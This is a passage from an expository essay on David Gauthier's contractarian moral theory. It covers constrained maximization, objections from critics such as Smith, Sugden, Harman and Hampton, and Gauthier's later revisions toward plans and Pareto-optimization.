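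A person who keeps an agreement usually ends up better off than if there had been no agreement, but a government that carries out a failed threat may well end up worse off than if it had never made one. Gauthier later gave up his view of failed threats, but this creates a problem for narrow compliance. Ann's refusal to deal with Bob while he keeps the 10 he stole leaves her worse off and has already failed to deter him, so it looks more like a failed threat than a kept agreement.

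### Pretenders

If people reward cooperators, someone may do even better by looking like a cooperator and cheating. In the example with *p* at 0.6 and *q* at 0.1, a constrained maximizer has an expected utility of 5/12. A pretender does just as well if she fools a quarter of the constrained maximizers she meets, and better if she fools more.

Gauthier admitted that pretending to be honest would sometimes be rational, but he denied that it always must be. Other people may be too good at detecting the pretence, or keeping it up may be too great a strain. The best way to seem honest may be to become honest, and someone who has become honest cannot stop being honest whenever there is a good opportunity to cheat. He also expected cooperators to get better at recognizing one another, since they have so much to gain from it. But pretenders have just as good a reason to get better at hiding, and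 he did not show that cooperators would stay ahead.

Gauthier's reply works best for people of ordinary ability and gives an exceptionally good liar little reason to reform. MacIntosh notes that Gauthier seems to accept this in his discussion of the ring of Gyges, a magic ring in Plato's *Republic* that makes its wearer invisible. A purely self-interested person who could deceive everyone and escape all punishment would have no reason to be fair.

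### Rival dispositions

Gauthier compared only two dispositions, and there may be a third that does better than both. The philosopher Peter Danielson explored this by writing players as computer programs. In *Artificial Morality* (1992), he called one of them a reciprocal cooperator. It cooperates only when it must to get the other player's cooperation. Against a constrained maximizer or another reciprocal cooperator, it cooperates and gets u″. Against an unconditional cooperator, it defects and gets 1, where a constrained maximizer would get only u″. So it does better than a constrained maximizer whenever there are unconditional cooperators to exploit, and just as well when there are none.

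Danielson's reciprocal cooperator is still constrained, because it passes up the chance to cheat anyone who would otherwise have refused to cooperate with it, so his result does not vindicate the Foole. But its morality is less attractive than Gauthier's, because it takes advantage of the most trusting people. Gauthier could reply that such conduct violates the Lockean proviso and that constrained maximizers should refuse to deal with anyone who engages in it. This would make exploitation less rewarding, but each person who refused would get u′ from an encounter that could have brought u″, and would need a self-interested reason to accept that loss on behalf of strangers.

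### Waiting for one another

The philosopher Holly Smith raised a problem that remains even if everyone is a constrained maximizer and knows it. Ann will cooperate if she expects Bob to cooperate, and Bob will cooperate if he expects Ann to. To predict what Bob will do, Ann has to know what he predicts she will do, which depends on what she does. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both consistent with how constrained maximizers should act, so their dispositions do not determine which will happen. If each waits for the other to decide, neither may reach a decision.

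MacIntosh tries to avoid this by making Ann's cooperation depend on what Bob prefers, not on what he chooses. Before either of them chooses, Bob can already prefer to cooperate with like-minded people. Ann still has to recognize that preference and count on Bob to recognize hers.

Sugden discusses a similar problem in football. One player is about to pass and a teammate is about to run, and they have no time to talk. If both choose left, there is a 10 per cent chance of a goal. If both choose right, the chance is 11 per cent, and otherwise they have no chance. Each player's best choice depends on what the other does, so right is best for either of them only if the other also chooses it, even though it seems obvious that both should.

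In a 1975 paper, Gauthier proposed a principle of coordination, under which rational people should each do their part in an equilibrium that is better for everybody than all the others. By this principle, Ann and Bob should both cooperate. Sugden objects that the principle does not follow from individual maximizing, because it answers the question "What should we do?", while a maximizer asks what she should do given what she expects of others.

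Sugden thinks Gauthier already had what he needed for a better answer. A constrained maximizer acts on a joint strategy, which means she looks for the best plan for both parties and does her part, provided she can count on the other to do his. Sugden regards this as a form of team reasoning. He recommends it on practical grounds, because each person does well to reason this way in the world as it is, and everyone does better if everyone does it. This is a plausible way out of Smith's problem, but it may not persuade the Foole to ask what "we" should do, since he has never reasoned that way.

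### Prudence and guilt

Suppose the argument succeeds and Ann keeps her word because she would have lost partners by being a cheat. Nicholas Southwood, in *Contractualism and the Foundations of Morality* (2010), doubts that such prudence can explain guilt. If breaking an agreement is only a mistake about one's own interests, it should feel like having made a bad investment, but a person who feels guilty is troubled by what she did to somebody else.

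Gauthier did not think that moral people are always calculating. In a passage that MacIntosh quotes, he left feelings out of his argument to avoid assuming that people are reluctant to cheat. He expected society to train them to feel guilty if they behaved like straightforward maximizers. In the last chapter of the 1986 book, he described a "liberal individual", who comes to value fair cooperation for its own sake and whose feelings support her morality. She can use the self-interested argument to reassure herself that these feelings do not make her a victim, because even without them she would have had reason to accept the same constraints.

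This is a good reply to part of Southwood's charge. The reason for having a feeling need not be what the feeling is about. Parents' love for their children may have evolved because it helped their genes survive, but the love is still for the children. In the same way, Ann's guilt can be about Bob even if she has it because guilt makes people better partners. Gauthier has more trouble explaining why cheating Bob was wrong. His explanation still refers to what Ann could gain by being trustworthy, and Southwood can say that her gain isn't what makes cheating Bob wrong.

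Other critics think Gauthier's account of rationality already assumes the morality he claims to derive from it. Michael Moehler, himself a contractarian, accuses him of moralizing rationality. Uzan-Milofsky similarly argues that Gauthier's idea of a fully rational person already contains the demand for impartiality. She also doubts that calculation alone can bring people to accept moral rules as their own, because they will naturally follow self-interest when it conflicts with mutual advantage.

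The charge is more convincing against the requirement that a constrained maximizer cooperate only on fair terms than against the comparison of payoffs, which uses only people's utilities and their chances of recognizing one another. In a Prisoner's Dilemma there is only one plausible way to cooperate, so the comparison gives the same result for a person who insists on fairness and one who would accept any terms better than mutual defection. Gauthier's case for insisting on fairness depends on his earlier assumption that the parties are equally rational.

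## How the book was received and how Gauthier revised it

Critics took up *Morals by Agreement* within a year. The journal *Ethics* ran a symposium on it in 1987. In 1988 *Social Philosophy and Policy* devoted a whole issue to it, which was also published as a book, *The New Social Contract*. The *Canadian Journal of Philosophy* ran a symposium that year too. Gauthier replied to many of his critics. As Uzan-Milofsky recounts, he at first defended nearly every part of the book but eventually gave up several of them.

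### The early collections

In *Ethics*, the legal theorists Jody Kraus and Jules Coleman disputed Gauthier's claim that rational people would keep only roughly fair agreements. They argued that an unfair bargain can be stable and that keeping it can be rational. Suppose Ann and Bob can make 120 together, and Bob offers her 40 when Gauthier's rule would give her 50. Ann would make only 20 alone, so if she cannot expect a better offer from Bob or anyone else, she has a self-interested reason to accept and to keep her side of the bargain.

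Gauthier assumed that the parties are equally rational and inferred that each would concede the same proportion of her possible gain. In *The New Social Contract*, Gilbert Harman objected that equally rational people can have unequal bargaining power. Robert Goodin later gave the examples of a collector, who may rationally concede more than the seller to get the one item missing from his collection, and a poor person, who may rationally settle for little because she cannot afford to leave without a deal.

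Harman thought that morality rests on actual agreements, which people reach tacitly and keep adjusting. In 1975 he had used this idea to explain why most people consider it worse to harm someone than to refuse to help. Everyone gains from a rule against harm, but a demanding rule of mutual aid would require the rich and strong to give more than they got back. So people settled on a strict duty not to harm and a weak duty to help. On this view, existing morality partly reflects people's relative bargaining power. Gauthier instead assumes equal rationality and the proviso from the start. Harman concluded that the impartiality in Gauthier's theory comes before any actual agreement. Gauthier could accept this, since he wanted a standard for criticising actual agreements, but he would then need to explain why someone who benefits from the existing agreement should care about the hypothetical one.

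In the *Canadian Journal of Philosophy*, Jean Hampton pointed out that people can also threaten to cooperate with somebody else. Suppose Ann, Bob and Carol make nothing alone, any two of them can make 100, and all three together can make 120. Gauthier's rule gives each of them 40, but Ann and Carol could leave Bob out and take 50 each. No other division solves the problem, because any division of the 120 leaves some pair with less than the 100 they could make together. Gauthier admitted that it was hard to say who should cooperate with whom in large groups, but he expected applying his rule in several stages to deal with this.

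In Peter Vallentyne's collection *Contractarianism and Rational Choice* (1991), Wulf Gaertner and Marlies Klemisch-Ahlert made a more technical criticism, showing that the rule needs changing when there are more than two parties. Suppose Carol's benefit from a project does not compete with Ann's or Bob's. Under one plan, all three get half of their possible gain. Under another, Ann and Bob still get half, but Carol gets all of hers. The largest concession is one half under both plans, so the rule ranks them equally, although the second is better for Carol and no worse for the others. The remedy is to compare the worst-off parties first and, if they tie, to compare the next worst-off. Gauthier accepted that his rule needed at least some modification.

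### What Gauthier had given up by 1993

In 1988, Gauthier wrote that he would have to abandon much of his core argument if the appeal to equal rationality turned out to be a moral appeal in disguise. In a 1993 collection he edited with Robert Sugden, he called that appeal part of "the flawed argument that I am now persuaded I must abandon".

Gauthier also stopped defending minimax relative concession. He had heard the economist Ariel Rubinstein speak at a conference. Rubinstein's 1982 model of alternating offers supports Nash's solution. Gauthier still had doubts about Nash's assumptions, but he accepted that such models undercut his account of bargaining. Anyone defending his rule would now have to show that it gives the same result as Nash's in the circumstances of the social contract.

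Gauthier had already revised two other ideas. In 1988 he conceded that the case for choosing a market depends on information about how different economic arrangements would work out. In 1991 he redefined morality as a constraint on the pursuit of one's aims, whether or not those aims concern one's own well-being. Uzan-Milofsky reads this as dropping the assumption that people take no interest in one another's interests.

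Gauthier kept the proviso, but now agreed that it is a moral premise and asked whether self-interested people would have reason to accept it. Critics had objected that it allows some hard bargains. For example, a driver who finds a motorist stranded in the desert may demand a huge sum for a lift, because he did nothing to cause her distress. Gauthier answered that he had meant the proviso to be only the beginning of morality. He also kept constrained maximization, which he still thought was the most fruitful idea in the book.

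Gauthier still held two of the theory's four main ideas in 1993, so Uzan-Milofsky's conclusion that it "had almost entirely collapsed by 1993" is too strong. But giving up equal rationality also undermined the bargaining rule and the case for narrow compliance, both of which depended on it. Without it, Gauthier could still argue that cooperators do better than the Foole, but he had much less to say to someone who would cooperate on any profitable terms.

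### From dispositions to plans

Much of Gauthier's work in the 1990s dealt with the gap between having a good disposition and acting on it. He drew on the philosopher Edward McClennen, who supported the project but thought constrained maximization was the wrong way to carry it out. McClennen illustrated his alternative, resolute choice, with the story of Ulysses, who wants to sail home but knows he will want to stop when he hears the Sirens. He can have himself tied to the mast, or he can decide to sail past and then do so. McClennen argued that people who are willing to pay for ropes, or for police to enforce their agreements, would do better still to keep to their plans without them.

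This identifies an ability that would be useful. It does not show that everyone has this ability, or explain why Ulysses should still follow his plan once he wants to stop more than he wants to go home. Gauthier tried to answer the second question in "Assure and Threaten" (1994). He proposed that a person should carry on with a plan if she can expect to do better by continuing than she would have done if she had never adopted it.

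David Hume's example of two farmers shows how this works. Ann's crop is ripe this week and Bob's will be ripe next week. Help with the harvest leaves the person who gets it 10 better off and the helper 3 worse off. Bob helps Ann after she promises to help him in return. She ends up with 10 if she breaks her promise and 7 if she keeps it. A person who considers only what she can still change would break it. But Bob would then have had no reason to help, and Ann would have got nothing. By Gauthier's test, she should compare 7 with 0 and keep her promise.

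Gauthier came to treat threats differently from promises. Suppose Ann threatens to damage Bob's crop unless he helps her, and he refuses. Damaging the crop would leave her at −2, whereas she would have been at 0 if she had never made the threat, so she should not carry it out. This argument gave Gauthier a principled reason to abandon his 1984 defence of nuclear retaliation while still defending kept promises.

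However, the test does not consider whether a bargain is fair. The motorist stranded in the desert is better off alive and poor than dead, so under the test she must pay whatever she promised. Gauthier would need a separate argument to release her from an extortionate bargain, since he had relied on narrow compliance to do so.

The test rested on a more general idea, that actions should be judged through the ways of deliberating that lead to them. In 2016, in a group of eight papers on Gauthier in the journal *Dialogue*, Chrisoula Andreou objected that the contrast between judging actions and judging deliberation is misleading, because knowing what someone is intentionally doing requires knowing something about her deliberation. If Ann carries in Bob's corn, she may be repaying him or trying to win a further favour, and anyone who evaluates what she is doing is already evaluating her reasoning.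 Andreou thought that the real choice was between judging actions and deliberation as a whole and judging them through time. Her distinction shows where the disagreement about the farmers lies. Over the whole exchange Ann gains 7 by keeping her word, but from the moment Bob has finished helping she only loses 3. A critic who thinks that only this remaining loss matters will not be persuaded by a shift from judging Ann's action to judging her deliberation.

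Other contributors to *Dialogue* returned to older parts of the theory. Kuhn defended the Prisoner's Dilemma as a model, and Viminitz attacked Gauthier's baseline. Discussion of plans had meanwhile spread well beyond Gauthier's own work. *Practical Rationality and Preference* (Morris and Ripstein 2001) collects essays in his honour on how agents can commit themselves. In an example from its opening pages, parents buy larger cars to protect their children. Because every parent does so, the roads become more dangerous for all the children, and each would be better off if everyone could commit to small cars.

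Gauthier's political writings changed in a similar way. Uzan-Milofsky describes how he replaced people who bargain over a surplus with people who deliberate about social institutions. A practice passes their test if every member of society would approve it after rational deliberation. Each deliberator represents the person he will become in the society they choose, so he does not yet have that person's settled plans. Uzan-Milofsky calls this change a turn toward Rawls. It also opens Gauthier to the objection he had made to Rawls, that the theory gives actual people no reason to comply. Andrew Cohen, reviewing *Hobbes & Political Contractarianism*, a 2022 collection of these writings, recommends rereading them to follow how Gauthier's views on authorization and law developed.

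### Seeking the best outcome together

A conference at York University in Toronto marked the book's twenty-fifth anniversary. In "Twenty-Five On" (2013), a retrospective on the book, Gauthier went further than he had in the 1990s and rejected the idea that rational choice is maximization. He argued that people who expect one another to cooperate should look together for a fair, Pareto-optimal outcome and each do their part, rather than each look for the best reply to what the others do. He called this Pareto-optimization. In the coin game, it requires both players to show heads. But if A has good reason to think that B will show tails anyway, she has no one to cooperate with and may show tails too.

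A constrained maximizer would have made the same choices, so Gauthier mainly changed the justification. He no longer has to move from the claim that choosing a cooperative disposition is rational to the claim that acting on it is rational, because the later theory counts cooperating itself as rational. But the later theory begins by rejecting the Foole's idea of rationality, whereas the earlier argument began from something the Foole already accepted.

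Paul Hurley, reviewing *Rational Deliberation*, a 2022 collection of Gauthier's papers, quotes Gauthier's reason for the change. Gauthier had come to find it implausible that a fully rational interaction could "leave on the table benefits" that some people could have had without making others worse off. This seems to imply that the ten people who abstained from paying for a public good reasoned badly, which Gauthier had denied thirty years earlier. But it is hard to say what any one of them should have done differently while the other nine were abstaining.

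Gauthier also restated his principle for dividing the gains, now called maximin proportionate gain. It measures how much of her possible gain each person receives:

proportionate gain = (what one gets − initial bargaining position) ÷ (best possible claim − initial bargaining position)

The principle selects the outcome in which the smallest proportionate gain is as large as possible. This is equivalent to the 1986 rule because a person's proportionate gain and her relative concession always add up to 1. Maximizing the smallest gain therefore also minimizes the largest concession. In the earlier example, where Ann could get at most 50 from the venture, a concession of one third is a gain of two thirds.

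Gauthier changed the role of the principle more than its content. In 1986, he presented it as the result that perfectly rational bargainers would reach. According to Hurley, he later allowed that other principles might be acceptable, provided their results were relatively efficient and relatively fair. Allowing other principles makes the dispute with Nash's defenders less pressing. Fairness also now helps to define a rational agreement, whereas Gauthier had once hoped to derive fairness from rational agreement.

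Browne (2017) argues in *Reason and Pareto-Optimization* that Gauthier's new theory faces a dilemma. If cooperation is rational because it benefits the group, then a person has no reason, as an individual, to cooperate. Otherwise, Gauthier cannot explain why defecting is not rational as well. In the coin game, for example, the outcome in which A wins $3 and B loses $3 is also Pareto-optimal. Gauthier can rule it out as unfair, but A still needs a reason to prefer a fair $2 to an unfair $3.

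Sugden reads Gauthier as a theorist of team reasoning, which makes it possible to accept the first half of the dilemma, since each person can benefit from reasoning as part of a group. Sugden also finds a tension in Gauthier's earlier work. In his 1975 paper on coordination, Gauthier rejected the economist Thomas Schelling's account of focal points, the options people converge on because they stand out. Yet Schelling relied on a practical idea of rationality much like the one Gauthier later used to defend constrained maximization. If it is rational to reason in whatever way works well for people who have to deal with one another, Gauthier had less reason to dismiss Schelling. The defence of constrained maximization still depends on how many other people reason as a team, so Browne's objection still applies for anyone who doubts that others will.

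In his last essays, Gauthier broadened his account of the reasons a person can have by comparing morality with friendship. A true friend takes her friend's needs as reasons to act, and someone who attended only to what she got out of the friendship would miss much of its value. Similarly, he thought, only people who treat a promise as a reason in its own right can enjoy the full benefits of a moral life. Benefit remains one standard for judging such practices, but people can also use the practices' own standards to judge how much benefit should matter.

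This is a better description of a decent person than the calculating egoist of the 1986 argument, and it partly answers Southwood's worry about guilt. It is a weaker answer to the sceptic, who recognises only one of these kinds of reason. Gauthier could tell her what she is missing, but she might think she could get most of it by behaving like a friend when it suited her.

These essays also say more about the kind of society people could accept, which Gauthier took up again in his *Dialogue* paper, "A Society of Individuals" (2016). Hurley reports that Gauthier wanted society to offer each person a range of roles that fit the life she might plan, and a share of the joint product that rewards her for filling her role well. Gauthier thought most societies fail this standard because a male elite takes most of the benefits.

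Hurley considers the late essays more important than the better-known earlier work and calls them some of the most exciting he has read recently on reasons and ethics. He also thinks Gauthier did not follow his own argument far enough. Gauthier still often described actions as ways of bringing about outcomes, but a person who acts from friendship or fairness seems to aim at treating somebody well, whatever else results. Hurley sees this view of action as closer to Aristotle than to the theory of rational choice Gauthier started from.

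### The book's standing

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Gauthier's theory as the most complete and influential contemporary version of contractarianism. Narveson, who defends the theory, grants that it has not been widely accepted. Both can be right, since the book set the terms of debate within a small school. In 2013 Gauthier wrote only that his approach had found a place among some people who are persuaded by neither Kantianism nor utilitarianism.

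The philosophers who continued the project kept its starting point but changed much of the rest. Neither Narveson nor Michael Moehler, for example, needed minimax relative concession. Narveson kept the claim that everyone has reason to accept a general ban on force and fraud, and as a libertarian he left the division of gains largely to the people making each exchange. In *Minimal Morality* (2018), Moehler reserved self-interested bargaining for conflicts between people who share no deeper moral views. His rule for such conflicts is a modified version of Nash's solution that first secures everyone's basic needs where there is enough to do so.

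Outside academic philosophy, *Mind the Economy/ Justice 130*, a column in the Italian business newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore, uses Gauthier to explain why looking only to one's own benefit may work in a supermarket but not in a team of colleagues. The cognitive scientists Nicolas Baumard and Dan Sperber and the biologist Jean-Baptiste André made more substantial use of him in a 2013 paper on the evolution of fairness. They asked why people often share the gains of cooperation as if they had agreed on terms, when no one ever made such a contract. They suggested that our ancestors competed to be chosen as partners, and that natural selection favoured people who shared impartially because those who offered too little lost partners and those who offered too much were exploited.

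This closely resembles Gauthier's argument that cooperators have better opportunities, but it does not require anyone to choose a disposition. Baumard and his colleagues also argued that being moral may be the most reliable way to seem moral, which is close to Gauthier's answer to the pretender. If they are right, they have explained why many people care about fairness without calculating. Someone who lacks that concern, and can hide that she lacks it, would still need a reason to acquire it.
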